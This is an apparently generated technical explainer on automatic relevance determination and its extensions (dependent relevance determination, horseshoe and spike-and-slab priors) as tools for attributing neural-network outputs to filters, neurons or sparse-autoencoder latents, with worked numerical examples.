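# Automatic relevance determination and its hierarchical extensions for attributing behaviour and reward to neural network features

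## Attribution, regression and priors: the background

Attribution means scoring each part of a neural network by how much it contributes to a chosen output. Suppose a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labels a photograph "dog". Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, count 22,720 convolution filters (small pattern detectors) across 49 layers of this network. Someone who wants to explain or correct the label needs to find the filters that matter most, perhaps only a few dozen, because a list of 22,720 small scores explains little.

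Automatic relevance determination (ARD) is a Bayesian regression method that produces short lists of this kind. It fits the output as a weighted sum of components and gives each weight its own prior variance, which sets how far from zero the weight is likely to be before the data are taken into account. It then learns these variances from the data, and many shrink to zero, which removes their weights from the model. ARD treats each weight separately. In *Dependent relevance determination for smooth and structured sparse regression*, Wu, Koyejo and Pillow (2017) coupled the variances of neighbouring weights, so that weights in the same region tend to be kept or removed together. They designed dependent relevance determination (DRD) with brain imaging in mind, where relevant locations tend to cluster. Applying DRD to neural networks is a proposal, and its usefulness there depends largely on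 whether a network's components have neighbours in any meaningful sense.

### Components, ablation and features

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off or alter separately, such as a filter, a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words in a language model). Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. Shah and colleagues divided a ResNet-18 into 2,306 filters and a Vision Transformer into 82,944 components, each a single row of a weight matrix.

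Ablation means replacing a component's weights or activation with a fixed value, such as zero or an average, to see what changes. For example, one can set all the weights of a filter to zero. As Shah and colleagues point out, the later layers still receive a signal, but it is unlike those they received in training, and the ablation score measures the response to that shift. The score therefore does not show how the network would have behaved if it had never had the filter.

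A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … , where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction.

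Each Wᵢ often seems not to be a single neuron. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours that have to fit into two dimensions.

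Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature makes others appear faintly active, but this interference seldom matters if features are rare. Large networks can represent far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

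A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the packing. It turns an activation vector z into a much longer vector h = ReLU(zW_enc + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the original as ẑ = hW_dec + b_dec. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + α Σ|hⱼ|,

where the second term pushes most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and each row of W_dec is the direction that goes with it. One latent from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which Shu and colleagues describe, responds to sycophantic praise and fires on phrases like "a generous and gracious man". A latent is only a candidate feature, though, and the rebuilding loses a lot. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the case of a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4: with the rebuilt activations in place of the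 real ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The case against using neurons as units of interpretation has weakened lately. Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One of their neurons fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but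 adds the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. This makes neurons a serious alternative to SAE latents for attribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Neurons also need no second network and introduce no reconstruction error.

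### Attribution as linear regression

Whichever units one picks, the simplest way to score them is linear regression:

y = Xw + ε.

Here y is a list of n measured outputs, X is the n × p design matrix, w is a list of p weights, and ε is noise with variance σ². Two kinds of experiment fit this form.

| | Ablation runs | Recorded activations |
|---|---|---|
| Row of X | One run, with some components switched off | One prompt or image |
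| Column of X | One component: 1 if on, 0 if ablated | One feature: how strongly it fires |
| y | The network's output on a fixed input | A score for the behaviour, or a reward |
| Weight | Estimated effect of leaving the component on | Change in the score per unit of activation |

Shah and colleagues use the left-hand version. For each image, they zero a random 5% of the ResNet-50's filters and record the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. They repeat this 100,000 times, then fit the weights by least squares, choosing w to minimise the squared error ‖y − Xw‖².

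They have more than four runs per filter. With fewer runs than filters, least squares has no unique answer. For example, suppose a network has three filters and its output is zero when all three are off. We run it twice, with only filter 2 off in the first run and only filter 1 off in the second, so the rows of X are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the output is 2 both times, the weights (0, 0, 2), which give all the credit to filter 3, fit perfectly, but so do (2, 2, 0), which give it none.

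*Lecture notes on ridge regression* (van Wieringen, 2015) gives the general argument. A matrix X with n rows has rank at most n, so if it has p > n columns, there is some non-zero vector v with Xv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to a solution gives another solution. In the example, v is (1, 1, −1). *Lecture Notes on High Dimensional Linear Regression* (Quaini, 2024) calls the part of w that lies along such vectors immaterial for linear prediction, which is true for the rows already in X. That part is the problem for attribution, because the aim is to find the weights themselves. In the example, a third run with every filter on would distinguish the two solutions, since the output would be 2 under one and 4 under the other.

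More data is not always available, and a few thousand scored prompts cannot determine the weights of 16 million latents. Weights can also be uncertain when there are more samples than variables. Van Wieringen regresses the activity of a cancer gene on four probes in more than 300 samples. Two of the probes have a correlation of 0.91 with each other, and their weights have standard errors of 0.38 and 0.30, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for the other two. The regression cannot separate the effects of the correlated probes. Latents that tend to fire together should cause the same problem.

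### How a prior supplies an answer

A Bayesian analysis breaks the tie with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses which values are plausible before the data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the data given the weights) and dividing by a constant so that the result is a probability distribution gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data. That constant is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

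One weight and one observation are enough to see all of these at work. Let y = w + ε with noise variance 1, and let the prior on w be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. The posterior is then Gaussian too, with mean yv/(v + 1) and variance v/(v + 1). The marginal likelihood is the density at y of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v + 1. Suppose y = 3:

| Prior variance v | Posterior mean of w | Marginal likelihood |
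|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 0.038 |

The marginal likelihood is highest at v = y² − 1 = 8. With v = 0 the weight has to be zero, which makes an observation of 3 very unlikely. With v = 100 the posterior mean is very close to the observation, but the marginal likelihood is lower because the prior puts most of its probability on values far from 3, such as 10 or −12. If y had been 0.5, the formula would give a negative number, and the marginal likelihood would be highest at v = 0, which removes the weight. ARD does the same with many weights at once.

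MacKay's *Bayesian interpolation* used the marginal likelihood in this way to compare priors, and noted that it has Occam's razor built in. In the blog exchange *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay later described the marginal likelihood as the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor", which penalises flexibility that isn't needed to fit the data.

Ridge regression and the lasso each find the peak of the posterior under a particular prior on the weights. Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σwⱼ², and the lasso minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ|wⱼ|. Up to a constant, the log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior. A Gaussian prior with variance v contributes −wⱼ²/2v for each weight, which is the ridge penalty with λ = σ²/v, where σ² is the noise variance. A Laplace prior, whose density falls off as exp(−|wⱼ|/b) from a sharp peak at zero, contributes −|wⱼ|/b, which is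 the lasso penalty with λ = 2σ²/b.

*On the geometry of Bayesian inference* (2017) compares the Gaussian and Laplace priors after matching their variances, which requires v = 2b². With v = 2 and b = 1 in the one-weight example, ridge multiplies the observation by two thirds and the lasso moves it one unit towards zero. Both turn an observation of 3 into 2. An observation of 0.5 becomes 0.33 under ridge and exactly 0 under the lasso, so only the lasso drops the feature from the list. Both estimates are peaks of their posteriors. *Regularization* notes that the ridge estimate is also the posterior mean but the lasso estimate is not, and averaging over the lasso's posterior would generally give small non-zero weights instead of zeros.

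With a very light penalty, ridge gives the three filters weights of (⅔, ⅔, 4/3) and the lasso gives them weights of (0, 0, 2). Each method returns a single answer although the data do not determine one, and the difference between the answers comes entirely from the prior. If filters 1 and 2 were actually responsible, the lasso has selected the wrong filter, and no one could detect the error from the two runs. Van Wieringen notes that the prior's influence fades as samples accumulate but cannot be neglected when they are few, as is always the case in attribution with more components than runs.

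### Sparsity, structure and additivity

Relevance priors rest on several easily confused assumptions. One is sparsity, the assumption that few weights matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, offer some of the best evidence for sparsity in a language model. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass through the network, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But the weak neurons differ from one input to the next, so the finding supports sparsity for a single answer better than for a behaviour averaged over thousands of prompts. Sparsity also depends on which columns the regression uses. A feature that the network spreads over 200 neurons needs 200 weights if each column is a neuron, but perhaps only one if the columns are chosen differently.

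Structure is the further assumption that the relevant weights lie close together, a pattern Wu and colleagues call region sparsity. Forty relevant filters scattered over 49 layers are sparse but not structured. An older method, the group lasso, keeps or drops whole groups of weights, but the user usually has to specify the groups in advance. DRD needs only distances between weights, which brain scans provide because every measurement has a location in the head. Using neighbouring weights as evidence can help detect a weak signal when the clusters are real, but otherwise it can keep irrelevant weights and remove isolated relevant ones.

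The linear model Xw assumes additivity, meaning that effects sum, whatever prior one chooses. Shah and colleagues concede that this assumption is plainly false of networks as such, but find that their additive scores still predict the results of new random ablations well. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that additivity can fail badly for features. Hewitt trained pairs of steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to bring about a behaviour. Each vector worked for its own task, but their sum steered the model to a third, unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so the result does not show how often additivity fails.

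A much simpler example of failure can be found without a search. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, the output is 0 when both are off and 1 otherwise. Least squares over the four possible runs gives each component a weight of one half, and its prediction is wrong by a quarter in every run.

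## Automatic relevance determination: one prior variance per weight

ARD keeps the linear model and its assumption of additivity, and changes only the prior. It was developed for neural networks because ordinary training gives non-zero weights to useless inputs that correlate with the output by chance in a finite dataset. MacKay and Radford Neal gave each input its own regularisation constant, which sets how strongly training pulls that input's weights towards zero. They chose the constants by maximising the evidence, using a framework MacKay published in 1992. *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), based on Neal's 1994 thesis, is the other standard early reference.

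In *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* (1996), MacKay describes using ARD to win a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use from the weather and the time. To see how much ARD had contributed, MacKay trained the finished networks further with only three shared constants, and in most cases their errors on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. The benefit was smaller on the contest's test data, where ARD improved the predictions for electricity and cooling water but slightly worsened those for heating water.

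*Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) applied the idea to linear regression with one prior variance per weight, the form that suits attribution. In a relevance vector machine, each column of X holds the similarity of every training example to one particular example, so there are about as many weights as examples. Fitting removes most of the columns, and Tipping used the name "relevance vectors" for the examples whose columns remain. The method predicted about as well as the support vector machine, a leading method at the time, and typically used far fewer examples to make its predictions.

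### The model and its evidence

Each weight wⱼ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance vⱼ. Let V be the diagonal matrix of these variances. If we hold them fixed, the posterior over the weights is Gaussian, with covariance M and mean μ:

M = (XᵀX/σ² + V⁻¹)⁻¹,  μ = MXᵀy/σ².

The first term in the bracket comes from the data and the second from the prior. When vⱼ is tiny, 1/vⱼ is huge and keeps wⱼ close to zero almost regardless of the data. Tipping and many later papers use 1/vⱼ as the hyperparameter instead of vⱼ, so pruning a weight means sending its hyperparameter to infinity.

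Averaging over the weights makes y itself Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance C = σ²I + XVXᵀ. The log evidence is therefore

log p(y | v) = −½ (n log 2π + log|C| + yᵀC⁻¹y).

The last term measures fit. Wipf and Nagarajan (2007), in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, write it as the minimum over w of ‖y − Xw‖²/σ² + Σwⱼ²/vⱼ, so it is large when explaining the data requires big errors or weights that are implausible under the prior. log|C| measures complexity. It grows with each prior variance, because larger variances spread the model's probability over a wider range of outputs.

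The earlier example of one observation, y = 3 with noise variance 1, shows the trade-off. Here C is just v + 1, and the best v makes the sum of the two terms as small as possible:

| Prior variance v | Fit term, 9/(v + 1) | Complexity term, log(v + 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 4.62 | 4.70 |

ARD finds the variances that minimise this sum for all the weights together, then reports μ. In the example of three filters and two runs, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ARD gives filter 3 a weight of 2.00 and prunes the other two, as the lasso did. The weights (2, 2, 0) fit the runs just as well, but they need two non-zero variances, and the highest evidence that pair of filters can reach is about 23 times lower. ARD's error bars are 0.07 for filter 3 and exactly zero for the pruned filters, so they don't reflect the possibility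 that filters 1 and 2 are responsible instead.

The error bars are too narrow because ARD treats the best variances as if they were known. A full Bayesian analysis would average over the variances too, but that average has no closed form. Tipping defended the shortcut by arguing that the best variances give nearly the same predictions as samples from the full posterior. This defence is good for prediction but weaker for attribution, since different weights can predict equally well (with two identical columns, only the sum of their variances affects the evidence). MacKay had warned that maximising over many hyperparameters can give results unrepresentative of the whole distribution, but thought it safe in the energy contest, where each model had 28 regularisation constants and the relevances of the inputs were probably close to independent.

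### Updating the variances

The best value of each variance depends on all the others, so the usual algorithms start from a guess and improve it step by step. Expectation-maximisation (EM) replaces each variance with the posterior average of the squared weight:

vⱼ ← μⱼ² + Mⱼⱼ.

MacKay's update comes from setting the derivative of the evidence to zero and rearranging:

vⱼ ← μⱼ² / (1 − Mⱼⱼ/vⱼ).

The denominator lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the data determine the weight. If the posterior variance Mⱼⱼ is almost as large as the prior variance vⱼ, the data have added very little and the denominator is near 0. After each step the algorithm recomputes μ and M. It can also re-estimate the noise variance by dividing the squared residuals ‖y − Xμ‖² by n minus the sum of the denominators over all weights. This sum acts as a count of the weights that the data determine.

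With one weight and noise variance 1, both updates are easy to follow by hand. This table starts them at v = 1 for an observation of 3, where the best variance is 8, and for an observation of 0.8, where it is 0:

| Step | y = 3, EM | y = 3, MacKay | y = 0.8, EM | y = 0.8, MacKay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 4.50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 5.57 | 7.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 7.32 | 7.92 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
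| 10 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.18 | 0.003 |

Both updates reach 8 quickly, but EM approaches zero very slowly, so stopping it early leaves many small variances that are still shrinking. MacKay's update is faster, but it can lower the evidence along the way, which EM never does. Wipf and Nagarajan point out that under both updates, a variance that reaches zero stays there, even if putting the weight back in the model would raise the evidence.

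### Why many variances reach exactly zero

Neither update lands on zero in a finite number of steps, so for a while it was unclear whether the pruning was real or a product of rounding. Faul and Tipping (2001), in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, settled this by looking at one variance at a time. Let C₋ⱼ be the covariance C without column j, and define

Sⱼ = xⱼᵀC₋ⱼ⁻¹xⱼ,  Qⱼ = xⱼᵀC₋ⱼ⁻¹y.

Qⱼ measures how much column j helps to explain the data beyond what the other columns already explain, and Sⱼ measures how much including it adds to the complexity term. With the other variances fixed, the evidence has a single maximum, at

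vⱼ = (Qⱼ² − Sⱼ)/Sⱼ² if Qⱼ² > Sⱼ, and vⱼ = 0 otherwise.

The zeros are therefore exact. The formula also gives an algorithm that avoids the faults of the older updates. Each step moves one variance straight to its best value, never lowers the evidence, and can bring a pruned column back. Wipf and Nagarajan caution that updating one variance at a time can get stuck in a poor local optimum when there are more columns than observations.

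The formula becomes very simple when the columns of X are orthogonal, because each weight can then be estimated without regard to the others. Let z be the least-squares estimate of a weight, measured in units of its standard error. Then Sⱼ = 1 and Qⱼ = z, so the best variance is the same as in the one-weight example:

v = max(0, z² − 1).

Raising v slightly above zero increases the complexity term at a rate of 1 and reduces the fit term at a rate of z². When |z| is below 1, the increase is larger than the reduction, so the variance stays at zero. When |z| is above 1, the posterior mean is z − 1/z, so ARD shrinks larger estimates less. For example, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0, 1.5 becomes 0.83, and 3 becomes 2.67.

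### ARD as a reweighted lasso

The lasso also produces exact zeros, and Wipf and Nagarajan showed how closely the two methods are related. The complexity term log|C| is a concave function of the variances, so a tangent plane at any point lies above it. Replacing the complexity term with its tangent turns each round of ARD into a lasso problem with a separate penalty for each weight. The algorithm has four steps:

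1. Set cⱼ = 1 for every weight.
2. Choose w to minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + 2σ² Σ√cⱼ|wⱼ|.
3. Set vⱼ = |wⱼ|/√cⱼ and recompute C.
4. Set cⱼ = xⱼᵀC⁻¹xⱼ, the slope of the complexity term, and return to step 2.

The first round is an ordinary lasso. With one weight and z = 3, it gives an estimate of 2. The penalty shrinks as the variance grows, so the next rounds give 2.42, 2.56 and 2.62, approaching ARD's answer of 2.67. With z = 0.8, the first round gives zero and the penalty never shrinks. Wipf and Nagarajan proved that the procedure converges to a local minimum or, rarely, a saddle point. Neither EM nor MacKay's update has this guarantee.

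They also proved that ARD's estimate is the peak of a posterior under an unusual prior, in which the penalty on one weight generally depends on the other weights, the columns of X and the noise level. Rescaling a column has no effect on the best solution, which is useful for attribution because SAE latents can fire on very different scales. A plain lasso would favour latents with large activations unless the columns were standardised first.

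ARD also helps when there are more columns than observations. As the noise goes to zero, its global optimum is the solution with the fewest non-zero weights, provided that solution is unique. Wipf and Nagarajan proved that no prior that treats the weights independently can give the same guarantee with fewer local minima. But this guarantee is of limited use if an algorithm stops at a local optimum, and the sparsest explanation of a network is not necessarily the true one, as the three filters show.

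### A third of irrelevant weights survive

The orthogonal case also shows ARD's main weakness, which is that it keeps many irrelevant components. If a component has no effect, its z is pure noise with a standard normal distribution, and |z| exceeds 1 about 31.7% of the time. ARD gives the component a non-zero variance whenever this happens. Random ablations of a ResNet-50 produce nearly uncorrelated columns, so roughly the same rate should hold there. ARD would then keep about 7,200 irrelevant filters out of 22,720, along with the few dozen that matter, which would be hard to find among them.

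Rudy and Sapsis (2020), in *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*, derived this rate and showed that it does not depend on the noise level. Less noise makes all the estimates more accurate and shrinks the unwanted weights, but just as many of them remain. Extra runs have the same effect, because they shrink the standard error and the chance estimates together. They concluded that anyone who needs the correct set of weights has to add something to ARD, and compared five ways of doing so.

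The simplest way to remove more irrelevant weights is to overstate the noise variance by a factor α. A weight then survives only if |z| is greater than √α. With α = 4, about 46 of 1,000 irrelevant weights survive instead of 317. But ARD also misses more real effects. The chance of missing a true effect of three standard errors rises from 2% to 16%, and for an effect of one standard error it rises from 48% to 84%. An estimate of three standard errors also shrinks further, to 1.67.

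Another remedy adds a penalty on the variances. The other three run ARD, delete some of the surviving weights, and repeat on the rest until no more weights drop out. They differ in which weights they delete: those with small estimates, those whose posterior density at zero is high, or those whose estimates are small compared with their posterior standard deviations. Most of ARD's false positives are small, so a simple cutoff removes many of them. In the orthogonal example, only 16 of the 317 surviving weights have an estimate larger than two standard errors.

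Rudy and Sapsis tested all the methods on simulated data with 250 observations and 250 correlated columns, of which 25 had real effects. These are averages over 100 trials:

| Method | Irrelevant weights kept (of 225) | Real weights missed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD alone | 65.4 | 2.2 |
| Overstated noise variance | 35.1 | 1.8 |
| Penalty on the variances | 60.4 | 2.0 |
| Cutoff on the size of the estimate | 3.4 | 3.2 |
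| Cutoff on the density at zero | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Cutoff relative to the posterior deviation | 12.8 | 2.7 |

ARD alone kept 29% of the irrelevant weights, close to the 32% that theory predicts for orthogonal columns. Adding a cutoff on size removed nearly all of them and missed only one more real weight on average. This simple fix worked well, but it depends on the real effects being well above the cutoff and on the columns having comparable units, because a cutoff on raw size is sensitive to scale and ARD is not. Rudy and Sapsis found that when the columns are orthogonal and equally scaled, all five remedies offer exactly the same trade-off between false positives and misses, so the choice of remedy matters less than where the cutoff is set.

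Setting the cutoff is difficult without knowing the answer. In the simulation above, Rudy and Sapsis used the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalizes each extra term. When they later tried to recover the equations of physical systems from noisy measurements, using the criterion led to superfluous terms, so they chose the cutoffs by comparison with the true equations instead. Even with this help, every method did badly on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos. The methods had to find its three true terms among 25 candidates, and the penalty on the variances most often missed all three. A researcher studying a neural network has no true equation to compare against, except in test networks with a planted mechanism.

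### What other sparse priors make of a weak effect

ARD keeps too many weights because it picks the single best variance for each one, and that variance is often above zero even for a weight whose estimate differs from zero only by chance. The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2009, also gives each weight its own variance but averages over the possible values. The square root of the variance follows a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts a lot of probability near zero and has a very long tail. The spike-and-slab prior gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a wide Gaussian (the slab).

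The table compares them for a single weight with standard error 1. The horseshoe's overall scale is 1. The spike-and-slab prior gives the weight a 10% chance of being non-zero, and its slab has a variance of 8.

| Estimate z | ARD | Horseshoe mean | Spike-and-slab mean | Spike-and-slab probability of a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 9% |
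| 3 | 2.67 | 2.21 | 1.78 | 67% |

The three priors give very different results for the weak effect in the middle row. ARD keeps it, with a weight of 0.83. The horseshoe gives a slightly smaller weight, but its posterior also has a peak near zero, which shows the uncertainty. The spike-and-slab prior gives odds of about ten to one that there is no effect. An estimate of 1.5 has a density of 0.117 if the weight comes from the slab and 0.130 if it is zero. These densities are nearly equal, so the probability of an effect stays close to its prior value of 10%.

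A probability of this kind is the most useful output for a list of relevant components. If we report only components that are more likely than not to have an effect, the cutoff is |z| = 2.72. About 6 of 1,000 irrelevant components pass it, and we miss 39% of components whose true effect is three standard errors. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If that is 50% instead of 10%, the estimate of 1.5 has a 48% chance of being real. ARD does not require us to choose a starting probability, so it treats an estimate of 1.5 the same whether the component is one of ten candidates or one of a million.

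Computation is the other obstacle, because with correlated columns an exact spike-and-slab analysis has to consider every subset of the weights, and 22,720 filters have 2²²⁷²⁰ subsets. The horseshoe avoids this search but never estimates a weight as exactly zero, so the user still has to choose a cutoff. Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*, list both priors among the directions for future work on ARD.

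### A relevance for each sample

The main contribution of Timans and colleagues concerns the rows of X. Standard ARD assumes one noise variance for all of them, so a few badly wrong values of y, such as prompts that a grader scored incorrectly, can distort the weights. They give each row its own noise variance σᵢ² and learn it by maximising the same evidence. The update resembles the EM update for the weights:

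σᵢ² ← rᵢ² + xᵢᵀMxᵢ,

where xᵢ is row i written as a column vector and rᵢ is its residual, the gap between the observed and fitted output. A row that the model fits badly gets a large noise variance and has little influence on the next round. The cost per round barely changes, since the expensive step is still a matrix inversion whose size is the number of rows or the number of weights.

They tested the method on nine tabular datasets, expanding each dataset's inputs into 256 non-linear features and turning 10% of the samples into outliers by altering their outputs. Their detailed results cover three of the datasets. The table compares the EM version with ARD using a single noise variance, and with Huber regression, an older method that limits the influence of outliers but does not prune weights. The last two columns give the effective share of weights in use, which is 100% when all the weights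 have equal prior variance and small when a few dominate.

| Dataset | Error against standard ARD | Error against Huber regression | Weights in use, EM | Weights in use, MacKay's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −32% | −12% | 29% | 7% |
| Carbon | −70% | about equal | 15% | 3% |
| Protein | −45% | −20% | 12% | 5% |

The large gains over standard ARD come mostly from handling outliers at all, which Huber regression also does. The advantage over Huber regression is smaller, but the new method uses far fewer weights. The last two columns matter more for attribution. EM and MacKay's update both try to maximise the same evidence and had nearly the same prediction errors, yet on the Energy data one concentrated the prior variance on about a quarter as many weights as the other. EM's slow approach to zero may explain part of this difference. Anyone who reads such a fit as a list of relevant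 features should check that a different algorithm gives the same list.

In one experiment, they ran 716 photographs of crowds through DINO-2, a pretrained neural network for images. They kept the network fixed and fitted a linear layer from its 384 output features to the logarithm of the number of people. They corrupted the counts for some of the most crowded images, so that about 20% of the labels were wrong, and ranked the images by learned noise variance. At first the ranking found corrupted labels about as well as a perfect ranking would. Removing the highest-ranked images and refitting kept the error stable as the dataset shrank, while removing images at random increased it.

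The improvement in error was modest, though, and the fit used very few of the 384 features. Timans and colleagues suggest that the corruption did little harm and that DINO-2's features are highly redundant for this task. Redundancy helps prediction, but it makes the features the fit kept a poor guide to what the network represents, because a different few might have predicted crowd size just as well. The experiment also uses human labels, so it tests which features help to predict crowd size, not which features DINO-2 itself relies on.

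The method can miss a noisy row if its combination of features is unusual, because the row can pull the fit towards itself, leaving a small residual and so a small noise variance. Timans and colleagues also warn against assuming that a sample with low relevance is an error. That mistake is a serious risk in ablation experiments. In the earlier case, where either of two components is enough to produce an answer, a constant output of 1 fits every run except the one with both components off. If the regression includes a constant term, the model can treat that run as noise and prune both components, even though it is the only run that shows their effect.

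## Dependent relevance determination: prior variances coupled across a region

When the columns of X are orthogonal, ARD keeps a weight only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero, whatever the estimates of its neighbours. Dependent relevance determination (DRD) couples the prior variances of neighbouring weights, so that a weight's neighbours also affect whether it is kept. *Sparse Bayesian structure learning with dependent relevance determination prior* (Wu, Park and colleagues, 2014) proposed DRD for brain scans. An extended version from 2017, which Wu and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019, added new algorithms and larger tests.

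### The prior

DRD needs a location χⱼ for each weight, such as the coordinates of a voxel (one small cube of a brain scan). It gives each location a hidden number uⱼ and sets the prior variance of the weight there to

vⱼ = exp(uⱼ).

Given these variances, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, as in ARD. The new part is a Gaussian process prior on u, which makes its values at nearby locations similar:

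u ~ N(b**1**, K),  Kᵢⱼ = ρ exp(−‖χᵢ − χⱼ‖²/2l²).

The mean b sets the typical level of the prior variances. Wu and colleagues used b = −8 in most of their simulations, which gives a typical weight a prior standard deviation of e⁻⁴, or 0.018. The variance ρ sets how widely u varies around b. With ρ = 36, u has a standard deviation of 6, so about 9% of locations have u above 0 and therefore a prior variance above 1. A location two standard deviations above the mean has u = 4 and a prior standard deviation of 7.4. The exponential therefore turns a smooth u into prior variances that are near zero over long stretches and large in a few places.

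The length scale l sets how wide the bumps are. With l = 100, the values of u at two locations have a correlation of 0.88 when the locations are 50 apart, 0.14 when they are 200 apart, and 0.01 when they are 300 apart. ARD is the limiting case in which l shrinks to zero, which makes the variances independent, and ρ grows without bound, which makes the prior on u flat.

The 2014 draft used a different kernel, which oscillated with distance. A reviewer quoted in NIPS's *Sparse Bayesian structure learning with “dependent relevance determination” priors* found it strange that some close weights would be anticorrelated while more distant ones were correlated. The reply was that some datasets may have sparse patterns that repeat at an intermediate frequency. The published paper uses the simpler kernel above.

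Neighbours in DRD have similar variances, but their weights can still differ in sign and size, so a weight of 2 can sit next to a weight of −2. Smooth-DRD also correlates the weights themselves:

Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = √(vᵢvⱼ) exp(−‖χᵢ − χⱼ‖²/2δ²).

Smooth-DRD keeps the variance that DRD gives each weight and adds a second length scale, δ, which controls how gradually the weights change within a bump. This smoothness suits brain scans, where adjacent voxels measure much the same tissue, but it would be a stronger assumption for a neural network. Two neighbouring filters may both matter to the label "dog" even though one raises its score and the other lowers it, a pattern that smooth-DRD discourages but DRD allows.

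### Four weights with one variance

If l is much larger than the distances between a few weights, they effectively share one variance, and the effect of coupling is easy to calculate. Suppose that k weights have orthogonal columns and estimates z₁, …, zₖ in units of their standard errors. The variance that maximises the evidence is then

v = max(0, average of zⱼ² − 1),

which is ARD's formula with an average in place of a single square. Every estimate shrinks by the same factor, v/(v + 1).

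Four neighbours with estimates of 2.0, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.6 have a mean square of 2.65, so their shared variance is 1.65 and each estimate shrinks to 62% of its value. The third weight stays in the model at 0.56, although ARD would prune it. If an estimate of 1.2 has neighbours of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2, the mean square is only 0.46, so the shared variance is zero and all four weights are pruned, including the 1.2 that ARD would keep.

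| Estimate | ARD | Shared variance | Shared variance, b = −8 and ρ = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 1.8 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| | | | |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Pooling does not stop ARD from keeping irrelevant weights. A group of four weights with no effect is kept whenever their squared estimates average more than 1, which happens about 41% of the time, compared with 32% for a single weight under ARD. The rate rises towards 50% as the group grows, though the weights that are kept also become smaller.

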